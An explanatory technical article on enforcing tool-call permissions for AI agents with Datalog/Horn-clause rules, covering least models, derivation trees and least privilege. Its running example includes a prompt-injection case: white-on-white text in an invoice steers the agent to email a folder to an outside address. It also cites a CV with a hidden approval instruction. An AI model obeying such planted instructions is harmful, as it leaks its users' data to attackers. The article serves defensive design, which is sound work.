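# Horn-clause permission rules for AI agents' tools, and when refusing whatever is not derived is safe

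## How AI agents use tools, and what a permission check decides

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, carries out a task by operating software tools. It might search a mailbox, open a file or send a message, choosing each step based on what the last one returned. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as a process in which a person states a task in ordinary language and the model calls tools repeatedly to complete it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for one connection standard, the Model Context Protocol. A growing share of these tools take actions.

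Permission rules state when an agent may use a tool. A program outside the model can check every request against them before the tool runs. The rules can be written as definite Horn clauses, which have a single conclusion and no negated conditions. For example, if a person belongs to a department, and the department may read a folder, then the person may read the folder. These rules and the facts supplied to them imply exactly one smallest set of permissions, and the program can refuse every request outside that set.

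### From a request to an action

A language model cannot open a file itself, so it relies on an application to do so. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the process. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with a specification of the arguments each one takes. When the model selects a tool, its reply contains a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each argument. The application's code reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The application then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which replies with another request or a final answer.

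A tool call is an AI agent's request to run a named operation with given arguments. Surapani and colleagues count both low-risk reads and high-consequence writes as tool calls. Reads belong in the definition because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next step.

A permission check can run between a tool request and its execution, but the application does not always control that step. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the application ordinarily learns of those calls after they have run. A check in the application's code comes too late for them, so the operator has to decide beforehand whether to enable each tool.

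Suppose an agent, ap1, works for Maya, who belongs to the finance department. Finance may read the ledger folder, which contains the folder q3, which contains the file invoice7. ap1 can read files, move files and send email. When Maya asks for a summary of invoice7, the model produces a call to the reading tool with invoice7 as its argument, the application runs the call, and the text of the invoice enters the conversation. ap1's right to read invoice7 has to be derived from whom the agent works for, which department that person belongs to, what the department may read, and which folders contain the file, because no single one of these facts grants it.

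### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Suppose the supplier who issued invoice7 has added an instruction, in white type on the white page, to email the contents of q3 to an outside address. Maya cannot see it, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may act on it. This is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content an agent reads in order to redirect what the agent does. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction for a recruiter's system to approve it.

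David C, who directs platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the weakness to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives Maya's request and the supplier's line as parts of one sequence of text fragments, and predicts the next fragment. Training can make a model favour the request, and marking the untrusted passage can help, but David C sees a good chance that no fix will ever match the one for databases. OpenAI similarly said in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

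Filtering out suspicious text gives limited protection because an attacker can rephrase an instruction endlessly. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. Christodorescu and colleagues note that people often want an agent to adjust its task to what it finds. For example, an agent asked to summarise a software issue may find that it depends on a second issue and sensibly summarise both. Prompt injection exploits this same ability, which developers cannot simply remove because people want it.

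Maya's company could add a line to the agent's prompt forbidding it to send ledger files outside the company. But that line would be more text in the same sequence as the supplier's line, and nothing in the application would verify that the model complied with it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trained rule as a statistical guarantee, which holds with some probability that depends on the input. The attacker chooses the input, so even if a model refuses correctly 99 times in 100, an attacker can look for the case where it fails. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompt against leaking data failed in all five trials, though with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model. A better model may follow the instruction far more often, but the application still could not stop the call when the model didn't.

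Some failures involve no hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly with five other cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. David C concludes that the designer should consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, then constrain the tools by means that do not depend on the model.

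### The monitor

A program called the monitor enforces these constraints. It operates outside the model and checks each tool call against the rules before the call runs. Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor called FORGE, and their description of it shows the order of the steps.

FORGE first suspends the call just before the application executes it. It then gathers facts, which are statements about named things, such as `member(maya, finance)`. Some give the call's tool and arguments. Others give the identity behind the call, which FORGE establishes by validating credentials. Others record earlier events in the session, including the documents and tool results that may have influenced the call. An engine then evaluates the rules over these facts. If a rule yields a refusal, the monitor blocks the call and returns an explanation to the agent. If the rules yield a permission and no refusal,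 the call goes ahead. If they yield neither, a preset default applies.

FORGE leaves that default to whoever deploys it. The choice matters because no set of rules anticipates every call. Under the closed-world default, the monitor refuses every call whose permission it cannot derive. At least one commercial product uses this default. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between agents and their tools that blocks everything unless a policy permits it. The policies are written in Cedar, an authorisation language designed by AWS, in which a refusal overrides any permission. However, the gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, it also has a logging mode that lets operators test a policy on live traffic before enforcing it.

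Under the closed-world default, the monitor lets ap1 read invoice7 because the rules derive a permission from the facts about Maya, finance, the ledger and q3. The supplier's line then leads the model to propose emailing the contents of q3 to an outside address. If no rule yields a permission for that email, the monitor refuses it. The monitor can do this without detecting the injection, because its decision doesn't depend on why the model proposed the email.

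A permission check's verdict depends on who supplies the facts. In the design described in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), the monitor takes the destination from the tool's registration and the purpose from the active task, so a destination or policy label written by the model cannot change the verdict. The monitor also waits until the model has filled in the arguments, because an ordinary tool can send the wrong data to the wrong place. In an AWS example, a rule allows a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least fifty items. The customer's tier comes from an access token, which the model cannot change, but the quantity comes from the model's own call. An invented quantity of fifty or more therefore passes unless something else checks it against the order.

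A verdict therefore covers only one call, with its particular arguments, based on the facts the monitor had at that moment. A permitted call can still fail. The monitor in *Agenra* (2026) deducts a permitted call from the agent's quota even when the outcome is unknown, and it rolls nothing back.

### Three principles from 1975

The reasons for building a monitor this way long predate language models. Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (September 1975). Levchenko (2017) reproduces their text in *Principles*, for a university security course. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* for deliberately applying these principles to agents. Of the eight, fail-safe defaults, complete mediation and least privilege apply most directly to tool calls.

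Refusing by default comes from the principle of fail-safe defaults, which is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue for it by comparing the effects of mistakes, which designers of large systems will make. If Maya's company lists the addresses to which ap1 may not send files and forgets one, a file can go to that address, and normal use may never reveal the error. If the company instead lists the permitted addresses and forgets the auditor's, the monitor refuses a legitimate email and somebody complains. Saltzer and Schroeder consider the second mistake safe because people will detect it quickly.

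That last step applies less well to agents. A person who is refused knows it, but a refused agent may retry or take another route to the same end, and Maya may see only the finished summary. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and escalate to a human reviewer in uncertain cases, which would let people learn about some of these refusals.

Complete mediation requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Agent builders can easily miss two consequences of this principle. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and it should reuse the result of an earlier check only with caution, because the authority may have changed since. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent whose operators evaluated its permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow,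 inherits its broad access, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

It can also be hard to say what counts as an access by an agent. Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and it isn't obvious how a rule about sending files applies to a click at a certain spot on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a system that checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where the action is recognisable again. The running example avoids this problem because ap1's tools have clear names.

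Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", chiefly to limit the damage from accident or error. This is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app, whose purpose is fixed and whose developer can declare in advance what it needs, because an agent's job depends on what the user requests. Christodorescu and colleagues work through a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only enough access to the user's account to reach that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions, and by that time it has read text from strangers.

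Maya's case shows the same gap on a small scale, since her request requires one file but the rules let ap1 read the entire ledger. A monitor can apply the fail-safe default on every call and still leave an agent with far more access than its task requires.

### What refusal by default leaves open

A monitor that refuses whatever it cannot prove permitted can still go wrong. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect, and the facts accurately describe the events, dependencies and identities that the rules mention. They also assume that the policy expresses what the user intended. If the policy permits something dangerous, the monitor will permit it too.

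Proofs about the monitor's code do not remove these assumptions. In *Agenra*, the core that checks calls has formal proofs, but some failures remain that no such proof could rule out. The monitor cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into the policy. A compromised directory can supply the wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. In ap1's case, a rule might allow email to the company's auditor. If someone has altered the auditor's entry in the address book, the monitor would permit an email that sends the ledger to a stranger. A trusted document-retrieval tool can also return text that an attacker wrote, as happened with invoice7.

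The tool for moving files lets ap1 change the facts that later permissions depend on. If the rules let ap1 move a personnel file into q3, the file is then in the ledger, which finance may read, so the next request to read the file succeeds. The file becomes readable without any change to the rules, through calls that were each permitted. Refusals can also do harm, since one that comes halfway through a task may leave files moved without the people who need them being told.

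In most of these cases the monitor derives its decision correctly from facts or rules that do not match the world. Facts can also be missing, as when nobody has entered a department's new member or recorded the withdrawal of an approval. The form of the rules determines whether such a gap makes the monitor refuse too much or grant too much.

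## Permission rules as Horn clauses, and the single set of permissions they imply

Maya's company can write everything that decides what ap1 may read as five facts and three rules.

```
acts_for(ap1, maya).
member(maya, finance).
reads(finance, ledger).
stored(q3, ledger).
stored(invoice7, q3).

in(D, F) :- stored(D, F).
in(D, F) :- stored(D, G), in(G, F).
may_read(A, D) :- acts_for(A, U), member(U, G), reads(G, F), in(D, F).
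```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". Lower-case words name particular things and relations. Capital letters are variables, which can stand for any name. The last line lets an agent A read a document D if A acts for a user U, U belongs to a group G, G may read a folder F, and D is in F. A variable keeps its value only within one rule, so G can stand for a folder in one line and a department in the next.

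The company needs two rules for `in` because `stored` records only the folder that directly contains a document or subfolder. The direct rule, `in(D, F) :- stored(D, F)`, covers a document directly in the folder. The nesting rule, `in(D, F) :- stored(D, G), in(G, F)`, is recursive, meaning that its conclusion can serve as a condition when the rule applies again, so it covers a document in a subfolder at any depth. Palumbo and colleagues chose Datalog for their monitor partly because it allows recursion. Without it, a policy's author would have to fix a maximum depth in advance. We can call the rule for `may_read` the reading rule.

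### Atoms, clauses and Datalog

An atom is a relation applied to a list of names or variables, such as `in(D, F)`. A fact is an atom without variables that someone has supplied as true. A rule has one atom as its conclusion and a list of atoms as its conditions. Logicians call such a rule a definite clause, and they treat a fact as one with no conditions.

Horn clauses are a slightly wider class than rules with exactly one conclusion. They are named after the logician Alfred Horn, who pointed out their significance in 1951. The rule "H if B and C" is equivalent to "H, or not B, or not C". A Horn clause is any such list of alternatives in which at most one lacks a "not", so it may have no conclusion. For example, `:- submits(A, P), approves(A, P).` rules out an agent both submitting and approving the same payment. This clause can never yield a permission. If the facts and the other rules produce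 such a case, the collection contradicts itself and somebody has to correct it.

Pure Datalog is the language of definite clauses whose arguments are only names and variables. *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog* (Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca, 1989) presents it as a database query language and a simplified form of logic programming. Datalog leaves out function symbols, which build new terms from old ones. With a function symbol `copy`, the rule `in(copy(D), F) :- in(D, F)` would put a copy of invoice7 in the ledger, then a copy of that copy, and so on without end.

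Datalog also requires every variable in a rule's conclusion to appear in its conditions. Suppose the company wants every agent to be able to read the staff handbook and writes `may_read(A, handbook) :- public(handbook)`. No condition in this rule limits A. Krötzsch's 2025 lecture notes, *Modern Datalog*, describe two ways an engine could interpret such a rule. It could let A be any possible name, which gives infinitely many conclusions. Or it could use only the names in the facts and rules, but then the result may change when someone adds a new name in an unrelated fact or rule. Adding the condition `agent(A)` solves the problem.

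Ceri and colleagues also separate the relations stored in the database from those that rules define. In the example, outside sources supply `acts_for`, `member`, `reads` and `stored`, while `in` and `may_read` appear only as conclusions of rules. If the monitor enforces this separation, a staff directory can supply the fact that Maya belongs to finance, but it cannot directly supply a statement that ap1 may read a file.

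### Applying the rules until nothing changes

An engine can compute the permissions by repeatedly applying an operator T. For any set M of statements, T(M) consists of M, all the supplied facts, and the conclusion of every rule whose conditions all belong to M once names have replaced the variables. T is a version of the immediate consequence operator. Applying it repeatedly, starting from the five facts, gives the following run.

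| Step | Statements added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | the five facts | 5 |
| 1 | `in(q3, ledger)`, `in(invoice7, q3)` | 7 |
| 2 | `in(invoice7, ledger)`, `may_read(ap1, q3)` | 9 |
| 3 | `may_read(ap1, invoice7)` | 10 |
| 4 | none | 10 |

Only the direct rule applies in step 1, because the nesting rule and the reading rule both need an `in` statement and none exists yet. In step 2, the nesting rule derives `in(invoice7, ledger)` from `stored(invoice7, q3)` and `in(q3, ledger)`, and the reading rule uses `in(q3, ledger)` to give ap1 access to q3. In step 3, the reading rule uses `in(invoice7, ledger)` to give ap1 access to invoice7. Step 4 adds nothing, so the engine can stop. A set that T leaves unchanged, like this one, is called a fixed point.

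The example contains six names, so there are 36 possible `may_read` statements, one for each ordered pair. The rules yield two of them. Most of the other 34 are nonsense, such as finance reading Maya, but `may_read(ap1, ledger)` makes sense. It is missing because the rules let ap1 read only what is inside the ledger, and they never place a folder inside itself. If the reading tool treats listing a folder as reading it, the monitor will let ap1 list q3 but not the ledger. The company may not have intended this, and running the rules is the easiest way to notice it.

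An engine can apply the rules in any order and will arrive at the same set after finitely many steps, which Krötzsch states as a basic property of Datalog. The finance and legal departments can therefore each contribute rules to one policy without agreeing on whose rules come first.

### Why there is exactly one smallest set

So far the ten statements are just the output of a procedure, and calling them the right answer requires a standard that doesn't mention the procedure. A set of statements is a model if it contains all the facts and obeys every rule. It obeys a rule if, whenever the rule's variables are replaced with names and the set contains the resulting conditions, it also contains the resulting conclusion.

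The ten statements form a model, but so do many larger sets. Six relations over six names give 216 possible statements, and the set of all 216 is a model because it contains every conclusion the rules could require. It includes the statement that invoice7 may read Maya. The choice of model matters because a monitor that consulted this one would permit everything.

There is a smallest model because the statements shared by any collection of models also form a model. The shared statements include the facts, since every model contains them. If they also include all the conditions of a rule, then every model in the collection contains those conditions and therefore the conclusion, so the conclusion is shared too. This applies to the collection of all models, which has at least one member, the set of all 216 statements. The statements shared by all models therefore form a model that lies inside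 every other, called the least model. It is unique, because two least models would each lie inside the other and so be equal.

Ceri and colleagues call this the model intersection property and point out that it holds for definite clauses generally. It still holds if the language has function symbols, although the least model may then be infinite. The engine can run the definite clauses first and then check the clauses that have no conclusion, such as the one about submitting and approving a payment, against the least model. If the least model contains both conditions of that clause for some payment, then so does every other model of the definite clauses, and no model can satisfy the whole collection.

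Repeating T produces the least model. A set M is a model exactly when T(M) = M, because T adds nothing exactly when M already contains every fact and every conclusion that the rules draw from M. Adding statements to M never removes any from T(M), because a rule with only positive conditions still applies when M grows. Now let M be any model. M contains the facts from which the run starts. If M contains every statement reached at one step, then T(M) contains every statement reached at the next, and T(M) = M. By induction, M contains every statement the run reaches. The run ends at a set that T leaves unchanged, so this set is a model. Since every model contains it, it is the least model and also the least fixed point of T.

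Van Emden and Kowalski worked out this connection in 1976 in *The Semantics of Predicate Logic as a Programming Language*, which relates a logic program's fixed points to its models and its execution to proofs. In *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*, Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues later used the proof assistant Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, to verify that a statement belongs to the least model exactly when it can be proved from the facts and rules.

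For permissions, the engine should take the least fixed point, because other fixed points can include statements that are supported only by each other. Suppose a faulty link places folder a inside folder b and folder b inside folder a. The nesting rule would put a in the ledger if b were there, and b in the ledger if a were there. A set containing both `in(a, ledger)` and `in(b, ledger)` can therefore obey every rule. The least model contains neither, because the engine starts from the facts and would need one statement to derive the other. As a result, ap1 gains no access through the loop.

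### Two programs without a single answer

The uniqueness proof relied on each rule having one conclusion and only positive conditions. Without either of these, it fails.

Suppose the company writes that when an invoice arrives, ap1 or ap2 may approve it. This rule concludes "p or q", where p is ap1's permission and q is ap2's. The set containing only p obeys the rule, and so does the set containing only q, but their intersection is empty, and the empty set breaks the rule. There are therefore two smallest models, neither inside the other, and the rule doesn't determine which one the monitor should use. Krötzsch calls Datalog deterministic by design and notes that it commonly leaves out such conclusions. An "or" among the conditions doesn't cause this problem, because the company can write one rule for each alternative, as it did for `in`.

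Negated conditions cause a different problem. Suppose the company wants to stop two agents from editing a file at once, and writes that ap1 may edit it if ap2 may not, and ap2 may edit it if ap1 may not. In symbols, p holds if not q, and q holds if not p. At the start neither permission exists, so both conditions hold and both agents receive permission. If the engine keeps its earlier conclusions, as T does, it stops there, and both agents may edit the file at once. If it recalculates its conclusions from the facts at each step, both permissions disappear at the next step, return at the one after, and keep alternating forever.

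Ceri and colleagues define both of these operators and note that they have the same least fixed point for definite clauses, so an engine can use either. Krötzsch illustrates the oscillation with two rules, one making every human an adult unless underage and the other making every human underage unless an adult. He adds that a practical tool that applies rules one at a time would keep whichever conclusion it reached first. In the editing example, the order of two lines in a policy file would then decide which agent gets access.

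*The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) gave rules with negation a precise meaning that covers some programs of this kind. The method starts with a guessed set of statements, deletes every rule with a negated condition that the guess contradicts, and removes the negated conditions from the other rules. The remaining rules are definite clauses, so they have a least model. If it equals the guess, the guess is a stable model. The editing rules have two stable models, one in which only ap1 may edit and one in which only ap2 may, so the monitor still doesn't have a single answer. Stratified negation forbids any statement to depend on its own negation, which excludes this pair of rules and guarantees one result.

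Pure Datalog avoids the problem by having no negation, which limits what a policy can express. Ceri and colleagues point out that no Datalog rule defines the difference between two relations. The company therefore cannot write "everything in the ledger except the personnel files" unless someone supplies a list of the files that are not personnel files.

### What an evaluation costs

The evaluation must finish quickly because the monitor has to allow or refuse a call before the tool runs. It always finishes, because Datalog rules cannot create new names and so can derive only finitely many statements. The example allows at most 216 statements, five of which are there at the start. Every step before the last adds at least one, so at most 211 steps can add statements, and the actual run needed three.

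The same reasoning bounds the amount of computation as the number of facts grows. With d names, a relation with two arguments can contain at most d² statements. Suppose an engine tries every way of replacing variables with names. With six names, the reading rule has 7,776 possible replacements because it has five variables, while the nesting rule has 216 and the direct rule has 36. Each step would therefore need 8,028 attempts, and the four steps about 32,000. Doubling the number of names would multiply the reading rule's attempts by 32. This growth is steep but polynomial, because the exponent depends on the rules and stays fixed however many facts are added.

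Krötzsch gives the general result that, for a fixed set of rules, deciding whether a statement belongs to the least model takes time polynomial in the number of facts. If the rules can grow as well, the worst case is exponential. A company's rules usually change much more slowly than its files and staff, so the polynomial bound is more relevant for a monitor, though a relation with a dozen arguments can still make that bound useless in practice.

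Real engines also don't need to try every combination. To apply the reading rule for ap1, an engine can look up whom ap1 acts for and find only Maya, then look up her departments and find only finance, without considering any other people or departments. Krötzsch mentions an analysis of health records that ran 174 rules over 293 million facts. For agents, Palumbo and colleagues measured a median decision time below one millisecond at FORGE's monitor, in simulated airline and retail customer service. They used Soufflé, an existing Datalog engine, and their policies add stratified negation and calls to outside functions to pure Datalog. The guarantee of termination does not automatically extend to those functions, since a function that keeps producing new values can bring back the endless sequence of copies.

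The monitor usually has to decide only whether the current call is permitted, and Ceri and colleagues describe computing the whole least model for this purpose as wasteful. An engine can instead work backwards from the call. To decide `may_read(ap1, invoice7)`, it takes the reading rule and looks for someone ap1 acts for, then a department, then a folder. It finds Maya, finance and the ledger, and must then check whether invoice7 is in the ledger. The direct rule fails because invoice7 is not directly in the ledger, but the nesting rule leads to q3, which is. Apt and van Emden, in *Contributions to the Theory of Logic Programming* (1982), used least fixed points to characterise when such a backward search succeeds, so searching backwards and computing the least model agree on what the rules imply.

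Working backwards, however, can lose the guarantee of termination. The programming language Prolog accepts the same clauses but tries them in the order they appear, following one line of search as deep as it goes. Ceri and colleagues give a program about family relationships that sends Prolog into infinite recursion when its rules and conditions are reordered. The same would happen if Maya's company put the nesting rule first and wrote it as `in(D, F) :- in(G, F), stored(D, G)`. To find out whether invoice7 is in the ledger, Prolog would first search for anything in the ledger, which would require the same search again, without end. In Datalog the two versions mean the same thing, and an engine that computes forwards from the facts returns the same ten statements for both.

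Evaluating rules on a given set of facts is much easier than reasoning about what they do on every possible set. Palumbo and colleagues suggest checking a policy before deployment for redundant rules and for contradictions between rules that allow and rules that deny, but they warn that such checks are not always complete for recursive policies. Krötzsch notes that no algorithm can decide in every case whether some of a Datalog program's rules are redundant. So although the company can always find out what its policy permits today, it cannot always find out whether deleting a rule would change what the policy permits on some future set of facts.

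### Derivation trees

Each statement in the least model has a derivation tree that shows how it follows from the facts. The statement stands at the root. Below every derived statement stand the conditions of the rule that produced it, and every branch ends in a supplied fact. The tree for ap1's permission to read invoice7 looks like this:

```
may_read(ap1, invoice7)            reading rule
├─ acts_for(ap1, maya)             fact
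├─ member(maya, finance)           fact
├─ reads(finance, ledger)          fact
└─ in(invoice7, ledger)            nesting rule
   ├─ stored(invoice7, q3)         fact
   └─ in(q3, ledger)               direct rule
      └─ stored(q3, ledger)        fact
```

The longest branch passes through three rules, and the statement first appeared in step 3 of the run. Krötzsch shows that a statement always first appears at the step whose number equals the height of its shortest tree.

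An administrator who wonders why ap1 can read invoice7 can check the five facts at the ends of the branches for errors. This permission has only one tree, so removing any of the five facts removes the permission. But a statement can have several trees. If someone had also recorded `reads(finance, q3)`, the permission would have a second tree that doesn't mention the ledger. Deleting `reads(finance, ledger)` would then leave ap1's access to invoice7 intact, and an administrator who had looked at only one tree might believe it was gone. To withdraw a permission, the administrator has to remove at least one fact or rule from every tree that leads to it.

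Derivation trees also protect against errors in the engine. Fast Datalog engines are complex programs, and Tantow and colleagues point out that they are rarely free of bugs. They wrote a small checker in Lean that examines the trees an engine produces, instead of verifying the engine itself. It checks that every branch ends in a known fact and that every other statement follows from the ones below it by some rule. They proved in Lean that the checker accepts exactly the valid trees.

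Trees can become very large because they repeat a statement's whole derivation each time the statement serves as a condition. If a derivation uses the previous result twice at each level, the tree doubles in size with every level. Tantow and colleagues therefore also accept graphs, in which each statement appears once and later steps refer back to it. On a chain of 20 links, built to show the worst case, the tree was 313 megabytes and took 16 seconds to check, while the graph was 16 kilobytes and took less than a tenth of a second. The difference disappeared on a realistic task. They picked 1,000 conclusions at random from a medical vocabulary that produced more than 1.8 million facts, and every format took less than half a second to check. Permission rules are probably closer to the medical case, since folders and departments seldom nest very deeply.

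A monitor could use such a checker to refuse any call for which the engine cannot produce a valid tree, so that a bug in the engine could not create a permission. The monitor would need its own copy of the facts. The file format in Tantow and colleagues' experiments treats any statement without conditions as a fact, and they recommend listing the facts explicitly for production use. Without that list, a faulty engine could include `may_read(ap1, payroll)` in a tree as if it were a given fact. The checker also doesn't detect when the engine misses a derivation. A missed derivation causes a mistaken refusal if the rules only grant permissions, but with deny rules it could prevent a refusal from taking effect.

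Derivation graphs are also useful when some facts are uncertain. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) translates an agent's actions into a Datalog program and builds the graph of its derivations. The supplied facts have probabilities, such as the chance that a redaction tool fails to remove sensitive data, which comes from the tool's past failure rate. One can then use the graph to calculate the probability that a file the agent is about to send contains sensitive data.

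Refusals are harder to explain than permissions. When a rule derives a refusal, FORGE uses the derivation to explain the refusal to the agent. But when the monitor refuses a call only because no permission follows from the rules, it has no derivation to show. Suppose ap1 asks to read a payroll file and the monitor refuses. The engine can report that it found no folder that contains the file and that finance may read. It cannot determine from the rules whether the file is really outside the ledger or whether someone forgot to record where it is stored.

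## Least privilege, and why the least model does not guarantee it

The least model is the smallest set of permissions that the company's rules and facts imply. Least privilege asks for the smallest set that the current task needs, and the two sets can be very different. Suppose Maya's company replaces the reading rule with a more generous one:

```
may_read(A, D) :- acts_for(A, U), member(U, finance), file(D).
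```

Any agent working for someone in finance may now read every file the company has. The rule is still a definite clause, so there is exactly one least model and the monitor can enforce it perfectly, but that model includes permission to read every payroll and personnel file.

### Excess permission

Let P be the set of permissions an agent has in the least model, and N the set it uses when it carries out the task faithfully. The excess permission is P minus N. Under the original rules, P contains `may_read(ap1, q3)` and `may_read(ap1, invoice7)`. Summarising invoice7 uses only `may_read(ap1, invoice7)`, so the excess is `may_read(ap1, q3)`.

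The number of surplus permissions grows with the company's files. If finance stores another 1,000 invoices in q3, ap1 gets 1,002 permissions under the same rules. The task still uses only one, so the surplus rises from 1 to 1,001.

The word "faithfully" is necessary in this definition because, if N contained whatever the agent happened to use, an agent that followed the supplier's hidden line and read all of q3 would have no excess. The reverse difference, N minus P, contains the permissions that the task needs but the rules fail to grant, and each of those leads to a mistaken refusal.

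Real agents can have many more permissions than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub. One common type of access token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools on that repository. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published skills, packages that extend what an agent can do, and confirmed that 6,590, almost a tenth, took actions beyond the user's task.

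There may also be no single smallest N. Suppose Maya wants only the total of invoice7, which also appears in a payment register. Reading either document is enough, so there are two minimal sets of permissions, with no permission in common. The "p or q" rule failed to give a single answer for the same reason. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies this problem for the permissions that real services offer, where a broader permission sometimes implies a narrower one but many pairs have no such order. "Least" privilege then means a minimal set, one from which no permission can be removed without making the task impossible, and somebody has to choose among the minimal sets.

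The company can remove the excess in the running example by adding the task to the reading rule:

```
may_read(A, D) :- acts_for(A, U), member(U, G), reads(G, F), in(D, F),
                  works_on(A, T), needs(T, D).
```

With the facts `works_on(ap1, t1)` and `needs(t1, invoice7)`, the least model contains one permission for ap1, and the excess is empty. The old conditions remain as a ceiling, so if someone wrongly records that t1 needs a payroll file, ap1 still cannot read it unless the file is in a folder that finance may read. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a similar structure, with a ceiling for each role, a classifier that identifies the task, and a list of combinations that no agent may hold.

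Someone also has to delete the task's facts when the task ends. Otherwise ap1 could still read invoice7 next month while working on something else, and every individual check would be correct. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from keeping to least privilege over a permission's whole lifetime.

### Where rules can narrow access

Rules can limit which tools an agent sees, which individual calls it may make, what arguments those calls may take, what data they return, and what authority the agent may pass to other agents.

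An agent summarising an email does not need a tool that sends email. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, built a filter that shows an agent a high-risk tool only when the tool lies on the best path to the goal and the session contains a trusted authorisation fact, such as a confirmed recipient. They tested it on 80 tasks, each with three wordings of an injected instruction. Seven language models called the dangerous tool in 25% of the attacks when a simpler filter chose tools by usefulness alone, and in none of the attacks with the full filter. All seven completed every task that legitimately needed a high-risk tool.

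The 25% was the same for every model because the simpler filter left the dangerous tool visible in exactly a quarter of the tasks. The experiment therefore shows what the filters do but provides little evidence of how well the models resist injection. The result also depends on who can supply the authorisation facts. If the text of an email could establish that a recipient was confirmed, an attacker could make the sending tool visible.

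Hiding the tool doesn't help when the task needs it. If Maya asks ap1 to email its summary to the auditor, the sending tool has to be visible, and only a check on the call can stop the summary going elsewhere. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three widely used frameworks for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three control which tools an agent receives, but by default they do not check whether each call is authorised given its actual arguments.

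Whether a call is acceptable often depends on its arguments. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) criticises OAuth for leaving the arguments out. OAuth is the standard people use to let one application act on their account with another. A user who wants to send $100 to Bob can grant an agent permission to make transfers, but the bank never learns the intended amount or recipient. Finer permissions do not solve this, because the right amount for "pay a quarter of my card balance" is unknown until the agent looks up the balance. Arguments can also contain personal data that the tool does not need, which *ToolMinimize* (2026) removes before the call runs.

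A tool can similarly return less than it reads. If Maya wants just the total and due date of invoice7, the reading tool could return only those two fields, and the supplier's hidden line would never reach the model. But summarising the whole invoice requires the whole text.

Delegation can widen access again unless the narrower limits also apply to the sub-agent. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on access for the whole task before the agent has seen any repository text or tool output. When the agent delegates part of the work, it requests a grant for the sub-agent, and that grant cannot exceed the ceiling.

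Permissions that are minimal for each agent can still be dangerous together. Suppose ap1 may read the ledger and write to a shared folder, while ap2 may read that folder and email outsiders. Each may have exactly what its task needs, but together they can send the ledger out of the company. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, looks for such cases by graphing which agents can influence each other, either directly or through something one can write and the other can read. The graph shows which combinations are possible, but an administrator must still judge which ones matter.

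### Who writes the rules for a task

Each of these levels requires someone to know what the task needs. A person can write this down for a fixed set of tasks. In the experiments in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a reviewed file lists the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model cannot add to it. This gives a reviewer full control, but ap1 will receive requests that nobody foresaw.

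*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) infers the permissions instead. The agent submits a plan listing the tools it intends to call. MiniScope reads from the OAuth configuration which tools each permission covers, and treats a permission that covers more tools as more sensitive. A solver then finds the least sensitive combination of permissions that covers the plan, the user approves it, and the monitor rejects any call outside it. Because the agent is untrusted, its plan may ask for too much, and MiniScope relies on the user to catch this. MiniScope also cannot distinguish between calls covered by the same permission. If Maya lets ap1 read one email and the service offers only a permission to read all of them, a hijacked agent can read the rest.

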